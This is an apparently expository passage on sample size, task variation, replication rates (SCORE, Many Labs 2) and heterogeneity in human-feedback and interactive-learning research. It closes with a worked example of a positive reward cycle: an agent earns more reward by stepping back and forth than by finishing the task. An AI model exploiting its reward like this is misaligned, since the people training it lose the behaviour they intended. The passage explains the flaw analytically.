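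Whether a sample is too small depends on the size of the effect being measured. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the first-born children of the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to be girls than those of other parents (p = 0.015). Most known influences on the sex ratio change it by about one percentage point or less. If the true difference were one point, a statistically significant result from this survey would have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction and would on average be about eight times too large.

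### Thousands of labels from 15 people

Interactive learning experiments can look much larger than they are, because each participant gives a lot of feedback. If 15 people each label 200 video clips, the researchers have 3,000 labels. But a person who dislikes jerky movements will probably mark down every clip that contains them, so the researchers learn little from that person's later labels about what anyone else would prefer.

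A standard formula gives the number of independent labels that would be equally informative about the average person:

effective number = total labels / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of labels per person and ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same person. With m = 200 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 3,000 labels are equivalent to about 144 independent ones. Doubling the labels per person to 400 raises this only to 147, and further labeling by the same people cannot raise it past 150. Thirty people giving 100 labels each would also produce 3,000 labels, but these would be equivalent to about 275 independent ones.

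Having 3,000 labels from only 15 people matters if researchers want to generalize to other people. If the aim is to train an agent that pleases those 15 people, the extra labels are useful. The mistake is to analyse the data as if 3,000 different people had each given one label.

Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* shows how serious the mistake can be by simulating 20 psychology experiments with the same true effect. Each had 20 new participants who completed 200 trials. When the analysis ignored which trials came from which person, each experiment's 95% interval was so narrow that most of the other experiments' estimates fell well outside it. When the analysis allowed each person a different baseline and a different response to the treatment, the intervals were much wider and accurate.

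*From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026), a grid-world study, has this problem to some extent. In it, 26 people, most of them university students, taught an agent to follow a hidden path across a 5-by-10 grid. In the new method, trainers wrote comments such as "Go above the clock", and a language model converted these into rewards for particular squares. Other methods had trainers choose the better of two paths, or used only the positive or negative tone of their comments. The trainers gave 772 pieces of feedback, four for each run of the experiment.

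Martín-Urcelay and colleagues had 193 runs, or about seven per person, and compared the methods with a test that treats every run as independent. Each participant used two of the four versions of feedback, so if the split was even, the roughly 50 runs per version came from about 13 people.

Trainers who used the new method with instructions on how to phrase their comments did significantly better than those who chose between paths (p = 0.0024). If two runs by the same person correlated at 0.3, a rough correction would raise the p-value to about 0.03; if they correlated at 0.5, it would be about 0.06. The correction is rough partly because some people used both methods. The evidence is therefore weaker than the published p-value implies, but there is still some. The agent also learned the exact path in 25.5% of runs with the new method and in none of the runs with comparisons, a difference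 that looks too large to be an accident of who took part.

### One task is a sample of one

In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni puts Brunswik's complaint about the neglect of tasks in statistical terms. An analysis can treat participants as a random sample from a population (a random effect) or as fixed, in which case the conclusion applies only to those participants. Yarkoni argues that psychologists usually treat people as random but seldom do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly intend their conclusions to apply beyond the ones they studied.

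One of his examples is an experiment on cleanliness and morality. A cautious reader would conclude only that showing 40 cleanliness-related words to students in Plymouth changed their ratings of six particular moral dilemmas. The usual, broader conclusion is that cleanliness makes moral judgments less severe.

In simplified form, the uncertainty about a method's average effect across tasks has three parts:

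variance of the estimate = (variance between tasks / number of tasks) + (variance between people / number of people) + measurement noise

Recruiting more people reduces the second part and usually the third, but not the first. Suppose a feedback method has an average effect of 0.4 across tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between tasks. A study of one task with a million participants would measure the effect on that task almost perfectly, but its estimate of the average effect across tasks would still have a standard error of 0.3. Using ten tasks would cut this to about 0.09. If the effects follow a bell curve, the method does harm on about 9% of tasks, but researchers who study only one task cannot estimate this percentage.

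*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes the same comparison for brain imaging. Most researchers would doubt a study that compared five very different people in one condition with five in another, but many accept five stimuli per condition. Grid-world studies can easily use more stimuli, because a program can generate hundreds of mazes. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues used eight target paths on their grid, which is better than one, but all eight are variations on a single kind of task. They also tried the method on a simulated robot arm and a Rubik's Cube.

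*There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), a reply to Yarkoni, objects that nobody can define the full set of ways to measure or produce a psychological concept. The objection is fair. Researchers can draw mazes at random from a generator, but there is no list of all the tasks on which a person might teach a machine, so "a random sample of tasks" has no clear meaning. The reply also argues that psychology already has established ways to evaluate general claims, such as falsification, in which researchers propose a general claim and then look for conditions under which it fails.

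Falsification may well be the better strategy for choosing the next experiment. Testing a feedback method on a task where people cannot see the agent's mistakes would make more sense than testing it on a twentieth maze. But this strategy doesn't make the first experiment more informative about other tasks. Until someone runs those further tests, the general claim is a conjecture, and a reader who has to rely on it now faces the uncertainty that Yarkoni describes.

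### Sample sizes and reporting in practice

*Crisis Ahead?* reviewed nine meta-analyses of human-robot interaction, the field closest to early work on human feedback. The studies they covered usually had small samples, and most of the effects were small to moderate. The figures below are for whole studies, so a study with two groups would have had about 10 to 18 people in each. The example of 20 per group is, if anything, larger than typical.

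| Research topic | Median number of participants |
| --- | --- |
| Personal space around robots | 37 |
| Children's trust in robots | 29 |
| Design of robots for work | 22 |
| The uncanny valley (unease at almost-human robots) | 21 |

Many of the original papers also left out basic statistics such as means and standard deviations, so the meta-analysts had to exclude some studies.

In human-computer interaction more broadly, a 2016 survey by Caine found a median of 20 participants in user studies at leading venues such as CHI, the field's main conference (cited in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, 2026). In psychology, the median sample was also small in 1995, at 40, but had grown to 122.5 by 2019, according to *Increasing Sample Sizes in Psychology over Time*, which covers 3,176 studies in six journals.

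Few researchers in human-robot interaction explain how they chose their sample size. *Have I Got the Power?* (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022) reviews 68 papers with human experiments from two conferences. Only five reported a power analysis, and only three of those analyses preceded data collection. Bartlett and colleagues calculate that detecting an effect size of 0.5 with 80% power takes 64 people per group, while 30 per group gives only about 48% power.

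More recent audits have found similar gaps in reporting. *Sample Size Justifications and Open Science Practices in Human Factors (2020–2024)* (Moussaoui, Marra-Dotts and colleagues, 2025) examined every article the journal *Human Factors* published in those five years. Most did not mention practices such as explaining the sample size, registering the analysis plan in advance or sharing data. *Open Science Practices by Early Career HCI Researchers* (2024) cites an audit that found 7% of CHI 2022 papers shared raw data and 17% shared processed data.

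Collins (2025) is harsher in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*. He had read hundreds of experiments on how people make decisions with AI, looking for ideas to use in financial services, and estimates that fewer than 10% had openly available data. When he emailed authors for their data and materials, about 20% replied within a day and most never replied. He expects practitioners to drop whatever doesn't work. He doesn't expect a wave of failed replications, because rebuilding each study's custom software costs too much.

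This is one reader's impression, not a systematic audit, and it concerns research on AI-assisted decisions rather than on teaching machines. But his point about cost also applies to interactive learning, where each experiment tends to have its own agent and interface. Cost is less of a worry when researchers release their code and prompts, as Martín-Urcelay and colleagues did.

Some recent papers acknowledge that their samples are small. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) compared two tools with ten people using each and reported an effect size of about 0.89. It calculates that if this is the true effect, a simple comparison of the groups would have 47% power. The real power is probably lower, because an effect estimated from so few people can easily be too large. If the true effect were 0.5, the power would be less than 20%.

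### The case for small studies

The calculations so far have mostly compared separate groups of people. Researchers can detect much smaller effects by having every participant try both methods, so that differences in skill or patience cancel out. *Bloom* (2025), a study of a health-coaching app with a built-in language model, reports that its 54 participants were enough to reliably detect changes as small as 0.39 standard deviations within people, but only differences of 0.78 or more between two groups.

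The gain can be even larger, because the 0.39 is in standard deviations of the change in each person's score between methods. If participants' scores under two methods correlate at 0.8, the changes vary less than the scores, and 54 people are enough to detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation in the original scores. The drawback is that someone who has spent half an hour training an agent will probably be better at training the next one, whichever method it uses. Randomizing the order, as Martín-Urcelay and colleagues did, stops this from consistently favouring one method.

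Small samples are also enough to detect large effects. Two groups of 20 have about 80% power when d is 0.9, and some effects in interactive learning are far larger than that. Knox and Stone, for example, established TAMER's early lead in Tetris without hundreds of trainers.

Showing that something is possible takes even less data. Examples include the backflipping robot and the Rubik's Cube task in *From Words To Rewards*, where an agent learned to make an orange X on one face after ten written comments, while an agent trained on a hand-written reward got stuck with three of the five squares correct. Small samples can also support somewhat stronger claims. If nine out of nine trainers succeed at a task, it is very unlikely that only half of similar people could do it, because nine random people from such a population would have a 1 in 512 chance of all succeeding.

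Fischer (2020), in *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, makes a more fundamental objection to demands for large samples. She argues that requiring 64 people per condition almost rules out field studies, because many workplaces have fewer employees than that and a school class has only 20 to 30 children. Researchers would have to work in the laboratory instead, where the volunteers tend to be students and staff who are interested in technology and have nothing to do but interact with the robot. The title refers to medicine, where a protein that blocks a virus in a dish may still fail to cure anyone.

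Fischer also doubts that replication should be the priority. People respond to robots differently depending on their background, the setting and how researchers introduce the robot, so she expects many controlled results to fail to hold with other people or tasks, however large the original sample was. Yarkoni makes a similar argument about tasks, but he uses it to criticize broad conclusions, while Fischer uses it to defend small studies.

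Fischer is right that gaining precision about an artificial situation can mean learning less about the real one. But field studies have less statistical power for a given sample size, because real settings are noisier. *Are We Generalizing from the Exception?* (2025) tested three versions of a conversational agent in the wild with 188 people, or about 63 per version. It found no significant differences on the main comparison. Its calculated power was 63% for the effect of interest, and it would have needed 270 people for adequate power. A field study with 20 people may provide many useful observations about how people behave, but it can't estimate a modest average effect well.

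Bartlett and colleagues sensibly accept underpowered studies when participants are hard to recruit, or as a first step towards a larger study, as long as the researchers report the power and word their conclusions accordingly.

### Claims that a small sample can support

In studies of human feedback, small samples are most reliable for showing that a behaviour can occur and for finding the direction of a very large difference. They give only rough estimates of how common a behaviour is. If 6 out of 20 trainers do something, the true proportion could reasonably be anywhere from about 15% to 52%, even if the 20 are a random sample.

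Claims about the size of an effect are less reliable, especially when a paper became well known because its result was significant. If the true effect is near 0.4, a company adopting a new feedback method should probably plan for about half the improvement reported in a 20-person study, and for less if the method has only been tried on one task.

Small studies are particularly weak evidence that two methods are equally good. *From Words To Rewards* found no statistically significant difference between written comments and choices between paths when trainers received no instructions (p = 0.55), but this does not show that the methods are equivalent. The 25.5% success rate with instructions nearly equals the 25.0% that the agent achieved with perfect feedback about every square. But even if all 51 runs were independent, the true rate with instructions could plausibly be anywhere from about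 15% to 39%.

Showing that an effect differs between kinds of people or tasks is even harder. Suppose researchers split their participants evenly into experts and beginners to test whether a feedback method helps one group more. Each group has half the sample, and the comparison combines the uncertainty of both, so its standard error is twice that of the overall effect. Detecting a gap between the groups as large as the overall effect therefore takes about four times as many people. If detecting the overall effect takes 200 participants, detecting that gap takes about 800, and detecting one half as large takes about 3,200. Researchers need estimates of these differences to reweight a result for a new population, and an experiment with 26 people can hardly ever provide them.

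## Replication rates and variation between settings

Repeating a small study with new people is the most direct way to check whether its result was a fluke. Social scientists have done this for several hundred published findings, and only about half held up. Researchers disagree about why the others failed. The original results may have been false positives, or the effects may be real but depend on conditions that changed between the two studies. If effects often depend on conditions in this way, there is less reason to expect grid-world findings to hold for frontier systems, where nearly every condition is different.

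### Ways of checking a result

People use "replication" for several different checks. Moeller, Dietrich and colleagues (*Generalizability Crisis Meets Heterogeneity Revolution*, 2023) sort them by whether the data, the methods and the surrounding conditions stay the same. The table applies a simplified version of their scheme to the grid-world experiment by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, in which trainers wrote comments to guide an agent along a hidden path.

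| Check | What changes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduction | Nothing | Rerun the published test on the original 193 runs |
| Robustness check | The analysis | Allow for similarity between runs by the same trainer |
| Close (or direct) replication | The people, and so the data | Recruit new trainers and use the released code and prompts |
| Conceptual replication | The data and the methods | Test written comments on another task with another learning algorithm |

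A result can pass one check and fail another. Correcting for repeated runs by the same trainer, a robustness check that required no new data, weakened the evidence for written comments. A close replication would show whether the result depended on the 26 people who took part, but it would not reveal a flaw in the design because it would share that flaw. For example, if the eight target paths happened to be easy to describe in words, written comments would perform better again.

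Moeller and colleagues use "generalization" only for tests under different conditions, such as another culture or period. Moving from students in a grid world to professional labelers rating chatbot answers changes the people, methods and conditions at once, so it is a much more demanding test than any in the table.

Even a close replication is never exact. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country, depending on which features of the stimulus they think matter. Similarly, the grid-world study used a language model to convert the trainers' comments into rewards, so a team that repeated it with a newer language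 model would be changing part of the treatment.

### The SCORE results

The largest recent body of evidence comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a program funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that 865 researchers took part. They sampled claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in fields such as psychology, economics, education and political science, then tested some of the claims with reproductions, robustness checks and replications.

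In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) could get data for only 24% of 600 papers. Of the 143 papers they tested, 74% reproduced at least approximately and 54% precisely. The share that reproduced at least approximately was 91% when the original researchers had shared both data and code, but 38% when the SCORE team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

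For the robustness checks, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, found no effect or an inconclusive result 24% of the time, and found the opposite effect 2% of the time. Their effect sizes matched the original much less often, with only 34% of the reanalyses within 0.05 standard deviations of the original estimate.

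Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate 274 positive results from 164 papers. The replications had a median sample of 545, against 206 in the original studies, and other researchers reviewed the plans in advance. By the usual criterion, a statistically significant result in the original pattern, 151 claims (55.1%) replicated. When each paper counts once, the rate is 49.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 43.8% to 54.7%. The replications found no significant effect for another 40.4% of papers, and a significant effect in the opposite pattern for 9.7%.

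The rate depends heavily on what counts as success. The team applied thirteen criteria, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. Four of them show where the spread comes from:

| Criterion for success | Papers that met it |
| --- | --- |
| The original and the replication, pooled, show an effect | 74.8% |
| The replication is significant in the original pattern | 49.3% |
| The replication's estimate lies inside the original's confidence interval | 38.6% |
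| The original's estimate lies inside the replication's confidence interval | 28.6% |

The most generous criterion includes the original result in the evidence, which makes sense only if selection did not inflate that result. The strictest requires the original estimate to fall within the replication's confidence interval. A replication with a large sample has a narrow interval, so an original estimate that was twice the true effect will usually fall outside it, even if the effect is real. This criterion also counts a replication as a failure when its effect is much larger than the original. The second row is the most relevant for a company choosing between two feedback methods, but the last two rows are more useful if it needs to know how much one of them will help.

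The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, or roughly from 0.52 to 0.20 in the standardized effect d. The share of variation explained, which is the square of the correlation, fell by 82.4%. Four fifths of papers had a smaller effect when replicated. Some shrinkage was inevitable, because the team selected positive results and small studies exaggerate the effects they detect. The drop was larger in replications that collected new data (from 0.28 to 0.11) than in those that used existing datasets (from 0.13 to 0.10). A repeat of a grid-world experiment would collect new data.

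The best-known earlier project, by the Open Science Collaboration in 2015, repeated 100 psychology studies. Linden and Hönekopp (2020) report in *Heterogeneity of Research Results as a New Perspective* that only 36% of those replications were significant, with 25% in social psychology and 50% in cognitive psychology. In SCORE, the rate for psychology was 49.0% of 58 papers. The difference of 13 percentage points may not reflect an improvement, because it has a standard error of about 8 points and the two projects chose their papers differently. SCORE also found no clear trend by year of publication.

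### What the base rate implies for a grid-world study

It is tempting to conclude that an unreplicated grid-world study has a 49% chance of being right. But a replication rate is not the share of findings that are true. A replication can miss a real effect, and it can also confirm a nonexistent one by luck. With the usual threshold, the second happens about 2.5% of the time, because half of the 5% of false positives point in the original direction. If p is the share of claims with a real effect, then:

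replication rate = p × power + (1 − p) × 0.025

The median power in SCORE was 99.6%, which would imply that about 48% of the claims were true. But this is the power to detect effects as large as those originally reported, and most of those were probably overestimated. If the real power was 75%, the same replication rate implies that about 65% of the claims were true.

SCORE's six disciplines also did not include computer science or robotics, and papers qualified only if they drew a statistical inference from non-simulated human data. A claim about people, such as that trainers give more praise than criticism, is fairly similar to the claims in SCORE. Christiano and colleagues' finding that comparisons worked better than scores on simulated robots differs from them because software supplied the feedback. SCORE therefore provides almost no evidence about how often rankings of learning algorithms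 hold up.

Even for claims about people, the base rate is only a starting point. Studies in human-robot interaction typically have 20 to 40 participants, far fewer than the original studies in SCORE, which is a reason to expect a lower replication rate, though a very large effect is a reason to expect a higher one. People can use such details to predict replication reasonably well. In two SCORE projects, groups of human forecasters were right 76% and 78% of the time on their best measures, while always predicting failure would have been right about half the time. Automated methods were not consistently effective.

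A modest effect on how people teach, reported by a grid-world study with 20 trainers and a p-value just under 0.05, probably has somewhat less than an even chance of replicating. TAMER's early lead over other algorithms in Tetris is probably much more likely to replicate. These guesses apply only to repeating the same experiment. If a finding has a 50% chance of replicating in the grid world, and a 60% chance of carrying over to a language model once it has replicated, the chance of both is 30%.

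Replicating a result also doesn't validate its interpretation. Tyner and colleagues point out that an original study and its replication can share a faulty measure or another design weakness. They argue that the real problem is overconfidence, since an unreplicated finding does no harm to someone who treats it as uncertain.

### Measuring variation between settings

When several studies of the same question disagree, part of the disagreement is sampling error. Heterogeneity is what remains, the real variation in the effect from one setting to another. The usual model assumes that each setting has its own true effect and that these follow a bell curve:

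true effect in a setting = average effect + deviation for that setting

Tau (τ) is the standard deviation of these deviations. If tau is 0, every setting has the same true effect, and study results differ only by chance.

A 95% prediction interval is the range that should contain the true effect in 95% of new settings. When researchers know the average and tau well, it is the average plus or minus 1.96 × tau. Uncertainty about the average makes it wider. A confidence interval for the average covers only that uncertainty, so it can be very narrow even when effects vary a lot between settings. With enough studies, researchers could know that the average effect is 0.40, give or take 0.01, and still not know whether a feedback method would help in the next setting.

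Suppose a feedback method has an average effect of 0.4.

| Tau | 95% prediction interval | Settings where the effect is reversed | Settings where it is less than half the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.20 to 0.60 | almost none | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.01 to 0.79 | 2% | 16% |
| 0.3 | −0.19 to 0.99 | 9% | 25% |

With a tau of 0.2, zero is two standard deviations below the average, and about 2% of a bell curve lies below that point. With a tau of 0.3, zero is only 1.33 standard deviations below the average, and the share rises to 9%. For most purposes the last column matters more, because a method that achieves less than half the expected benefit may not be worth using.

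Reversals are more common if the published average is inflated. If the true average is 0.2 and tau is 0.2, the effect is reversed in 16% of settings instead of 2%. Tau may also fall somewhat, because Linden and Hönekopp found that smaller effects tend to vary less. Their formula for studies that aren't close replications, tau = 0.18 + 0.30 × d, gives a tau of 0.30 for an average effect of 0.4 and 0.24 for an average effect of 0.2. With a tau of 0.24, an average effect of 0.2 is reversed in about 20% of settings.

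Two real examples from the same survey have nearly identical averages. The link between working memory and skill in a second language averages 0.51 with a tau of 0.11, so nearly all true effects should lie between about 0.3 and 0.7. The link between intelligence and a test of reading emotions from people's eyes averages 0.49 with a tau of 0.35, so the corresponding range is about −0.2 to 1.2. A reader who saw only the averages would think researchers understood the two links about equally well.

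Many papers report a different statistic, I², which is the percentage of the observed variation that is real rather than sampling error. It is easy to misread because it depends on sample size. If tau is 0.2 and each study has 20 people per group, I² is about 29%. With 200 people per group it is about 80%, even though the effect varies between settings by the same amount.

### False positives or changed conditions

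A failed replication could mean that the original finding was a false positive, or that the effect is real but something about the people, place or period made it disappear. Researchers often call such an unidentified condition a hidden moderator. Anyone can propose one after a failure, so the better test is to repeat the study in many places and see whether the effect appears in some of them.

*Many Labs 2* tried to replicate 28 psychology findings, testing each in about half of 125 samples that together included 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen findings (54%) replicated by the usual criterion, and the median effect size fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. The Center for Open Science's *28 classic and contemporary psychology findings replicated in more than 60 laboratories* (2018) reports that the findings that failed to replicate did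 so in almost all samples. This suggests that changed conditions mostly don't explain the failures, since the findings would then have replicated in some samples and not in others. Tau, the standard deviation of the true effect across samples, was above 0.20 for only one of the 28 findings and around 0.10 for eight others. It made little difference whether people took part online or in a laboratory, or whether they came from Western, rich and educated societies.

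Goldberg and van der Linden (2020) objected in *The Importance of Heterogeneity in Large-Scale Replications* that the project had dismissed real variation. By their count, 12 of the 28 effects had medium or high heterogeneity as measured by I². They found this striking because the laboratories had all used nearly identical materials, and they argued that the figures were therefore a lower bound. They also noted that individual samples pointed in opposite directions for many effects, including some that replicated.

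The point about a lower bound is good, but the point about opposite directions is weaker, because sampling error alone would produce many such reversals. The typical sample in Many Labs 2 had about 120 people. If each sample were split evenly into two groups and the true effect were exactly 0.15 everywhere, about one sample in five would still show an effect in the wrong direction. With a true effect of 0.3 everywhere, about one in twenty would.

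The larger dispute is over how much close replications vary. Stanley and Doucouliagos (2019) had surveyed over 12,000 psychological studies and concluded that high heterogeneity made close replication unlikely to succeed. Most of those studies, however, were conceptual replications of one another. Linden and Hönekopp separated the two kinds:

| | Number of sets | Average effect | Average tau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
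| Close replications | 57 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Meta-analyses, mostly of conceptual replications | 150 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Their close replications include those from Many Labs 2, so the two results are not independent. The gap is partly due to larger effects in the meta-analyses, but tau there would still be about 0.27 after adjusting for this. Linden and Hönekopp calculate that a tau of about 0.09 would lower a study's power from 80% to 78% for a medium effect and to 70% for a small one. This drop is far too small to explain the failures in the 2015 project, which they think are more likely due to selective publication and questionable research practices.

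Simmons and Simonsohn (2019), in *Heterogeneity Is Replicable*, showed that effects can vary widely between studies and still replicate. They asked 508 people which of two names suited a rounded shape better, using 50 pairs of popular Dutch names for girls and boys. People strongly preferred Nora to Thijs for the rounded shape (d = 0.71), but for Liz and Luca the effect slightly reversed (d = −0.05). I² was 78%, higher than the 74% average that made Stanley and colleagues pessimistic about replication. When Simmons and Simonsohn repeated all 50 studies nearly two years later, the two sets of results correlated at 0.77. The expected correlation was 0.79 if the results differed only through sampling error, so each pair had essentially the same effect both times.

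Results could easily vary between mazes as they do between pairs of names. A feedback method might help a lot in one maze and hardly at all in another, and both results might replicate perfectly. A successful close replication on the first maze would then be good evidence about that maze but poor evidence about the second.

Some of the critics' arguments hold despite this evidence. McShane, Tackett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Large Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research* that large replication projects have either tried to eliminate heterogeneity or used designs that cannot measure it. A low tau among laboratories following one protocol shows that the protocol gives stable results, but not what would happen under a different one. Judd and Kenny, two psychologists whom Simmons and Simonsohn criticized, replied that nobody can recreate a situation exactly, so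 every replication involves some generalization.

SCORE's results also suggest that false positives are not the whole explanation. If the true effect had been zero in all 164 papers, chance should have produced a significant result in the opposite pattern for about four of them. SCORE found 16. Some of these reversals may come from flaws in either study or confounding in existing datasets, but at least some probably reflect real differences in people, periods or methods.

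When a close replication fails, especially in many places, the original result seems more likely to have been a false positive or exaggerated than to have depended on conditions that changed. Changed conditions are a much more plausible explanation when a conceptual replication fails. Most attempts to apply an interactive learning result to a large model differ from the original study even more than a typical conceptual replication does, so their failure is weak evidence that the original was wrong.

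### Variation from populations, designs and analyses

*Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) compared three sources of variation (population, study design and analysis) using projects in which researchers had changed only one of them. In one project, *Competition and moral behavior*, 45 research teams each designed an experiment on whether competition makes people behave less morally. The organizers randomly assigned participants to the designs, so differences between the results could not come from differences between the populations.

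Holzmeister and colleagues express the variation as a factor H, which multiplies a study's reported standard error to account for heterogeneity. H is 1 when there is no real variation, and an H of 2 means the standard error should be twice the one reported.

| What changed | Median H | Median tau | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population | 1.08 | 0.06 | 70 estimates from 13 papers |
| Study design | 3.36 | 0.23 | 11 estimates from 2 papers |
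| Analysis | 4.08 | not available | 5 estimates from 3 papers |

Like I², H rises with sample size, so the tau column is a fairer comparison, though only 46 of the population estimates used a suitable scale. It suggests that effects vary about four times as much between designs as between populations. The figures for designs and analyses come from very few projects. Most of the analysts also worked on the same data, which breaks an assumption of the method, so the ordering is more reliable than the exact numbers.

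An H of 2 makes a significant result much weaker evidence for a general claim. Suppose 30% of the hypotheses that researchers test are true and their studies have 90% power. Without heterogeneity, a significant result has an 88.5% chance of being right. If H is 2 and the claim is meant to hold on average across designs, the chance falls to 49.2%.

Design variation has the largest relative effect on the standard error in large studies. A test of a feedback button with 20 trainers per group has a standard error of 0.316, and adding design variation with a tau of 0.23 raises this to about 0.39. With 200 trainers per group, the standard error for that one design falls to 0.10, but the standard error for the general claim falls only to about 0.25. Once researchers have a few dozen trainers per group, a second task, interface or set of instructions is often a better use of money than more trainers.

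The low figure for populations is disputed. Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson objected that you can't measure variation between populations unless the populations actually differ. They reported much higher values of H for four well-known decision-making effects across eleven samples, ten of them online. In *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al* (2025), Holzmeister and colleagues reanalysed these data, adding a fifth effect and excluding people who had failed attention checks. H then ranged from 1.0 to 1.6.

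For one of the effects, H fell from 3.0 to 1.6. Excluding people left a smaller sample (4,037 of 6,438), but that alone would have lowered H only to about 2.5. Much of the apparent variation between populations therefore seems to have come from differences in how many people in each sample were paying attention. This is relevant to human feedback because companies hire labelers through platforms that differ in screening and pay. Holzmeister and colleagues acknowledge that most of their data come from Western, rich and educated countries, where variation may be unusually low.

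These results are mildly encouraging for applying findings about human feedback to new trainers, but discouraging for applying them to new tasks. Replacing students with contractors may matter less than replacing a key press with a ranking of four to nine written answers. Even a tau of 0.23 or 0.33 probably understates the variation to expect between a grid world and a large model, because a prediction interval assumes that the new setting resembles a random draw from the old ones. Psychologists estimated these values from different experiments on people, none of which involved moving from a four-by-four grid to a language model.

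### Explaining the variation

Bryan, Tipton and Yeager (2021) argue that most treatment effects vary, so researchers should expect conflicting results as long as they neither sample people and settings systematically nor measure what makes an effect larger or smaller. They call for a "heterogeneity revolution", in which researchers study this variation directly to find out where and for whom a treatment works.

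One of the best examples is an experiment by Yeager and colleagues, which Linden and Hönekopp describe. A short online lesson taught a nationally representative sample of American secondary school students that they could train their intellectual abilities like a muscle, and it slightly improved their grades on average. The researchers correctly predicted that the lesson would help low achievers more and would work best in schools where other students were supportive. A comparable study of human feedback would recruit trainers of varying experience, vary how easy it was to see mistakes in their tasks, and state in advance where the feedback should help most.

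Attempts to find patterns in how treatment effects vary between groups or conditions have a poor record. *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (von Hippel and Schuetze, 2025) describes how the psychologist Lee Cronbach urged his colleagues in 1957 to match treatments to people's aptitudes. By 1975 he was complaining that successive studies of the same treatment kept finding different patterns. In four large replication projects, about half of the average effects replicated, but only one in five interactions (differences in an effect between groups or conditions) did. A review of clinical trials found 117 claims that a treatment worked differently in some subgroup. Researchers had tried to replicate five of these claims, without success.

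Low power explains part of this, and the number of possible comparisons makes it worse. A researcher who finds no overall benefit from a new feedback button can still check whether it helped programmers, gamers, older people or those who trained the agent in the morning. Von Hippel and Schuetze use the term "no-but" heterogeneity for an apparent effect in a subgroup when there is no overall effect, and they advise researchers to be wary of looking for it. They recommend testing the difference between groups directly, adjusting for the number of tests, and shrinking the estimated differences towards zero.

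Even genuine variation is often hard to explain. Linden and Hönekopp took 22 large meta-analyses and divided the studies in each by the strongest usable characteristic that its researchers had reported. Average tau fell only from 0.37 to 0.33, so these characteristics explained little of the variation.

Bryan and colleagues are right that an average from one setting is an inadequate guide to another. But for human feedback, researchers will probably learn more by testing a few differences they predicted in advance, such as whether people can check the output, than by searching through everything they happened to record about the trainers.

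### Replication in interactive learning

None of the projects described above replicated interactive learning studies on the scale of SCORE or Many Labs 2, so the field has no comparable replication rate. *Crisis Ahead?* reviewed nine meta-analyses of human-robot interaction studies. But a meta-analysis of people's trust in robots, for example, mostly pools studies with different robots, tasks and questionnaires, so it provides little evidence about whether any one experiment would give the same result if repeated.

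Among the best-known papers, the closest thing to a direct replication is Ouyang and colleagues' successful test of InstructGPT with new labelers. The test repeated the evaluation but not the training, and the same company ran both evaluations. InstructGPT was also a successful conceptual replication of Christiano and colleagues' broader claim that a reward model trained on human comparisons can improve a system's behaviour, but it does not confirm their particular results on robots and Atari games.

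Other famous findings have weaker support in the papers that introduced them. Knox and Stone's Tetris result comes from a single group of nine trainers. Follow-up work often changes the method, so it is not a close replication. COACH, for example, makes a different assumption than TAMER about what praise means, so its success would not confirm TAMER's result in Tetris. Cobot's five months in LambdaMOO are nearly impossible to repeat because that particular community was part of the experiment.

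A direct replication of the Tetris study would be fairly cheap if the original code still ran. A new team would recruit trainers with a similar mix of backgrounds, give them the same instructions and fifteen minutes of training, and count the lines cleared in the third game. They would need to decide in advance what counts as success, because a result of 40 lines would confirm the early lead over algorithms that cleared five or none but would be about 40% below the original 66.

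Some claims about learning methods are even easier to check. When software supplied the feedback, as it did when Christiano and colleagues compared scores with choices, another team can repeat the experiment with new random starting points and no participants. Studies with human trainers are harder to repeat, partly for the reasons Collins gave.

These repeats would be useful even to people who care only about frontier systems. Suppose a company tries a feedback method from a grid-world paper on a language model and it doesn't help. The method may never have worked, or it may work only in grid worlds. Repeating the original experiment with new trainers would help the company tell which. If the method fails there too, there was probably little to transfer. If it succeeds, the company has good reason to look for the difference between the settings that made it fail on the language model.

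## Whether praise and criticism work as rewards

The Tetris study was small, but the idea behind TAMER has broader support. People seem to use praise and criticism to comment on behaviour and to teach, so an agent that treats them as rewards to maximise can learn the wrong thing. The claim about how people teach should be judged separately from the claim about how algorithms learn, because people could teach a large model the same way they taught the agents in these experiments without causing the same failure.

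### How praise creates a loop

Suppose an owner wants a dog to walk into a house three steps away. The owner gives it 1 point for each step towards the house and −0.5 for each step away. Walking straight in earns 3 points and ends the session. But a step back followed by a step forward earns a net 0.5 points, and the dog can repeat this indefinitely, so a dog that maximized points would never go in. Researchers call a series of actions that returns the agent to where it started with a net gain a positive reward cycle.

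Whether the loop earns more reward than finishing depends on the discount factor. At 0.9, walking straight in earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, while walking up to the door and then stepping back and forth forever earns about 3.6. At 0.8, going in is slightly better, at 2.44 against 2.33. At 0, as in TAMER, the dog always moves forward.

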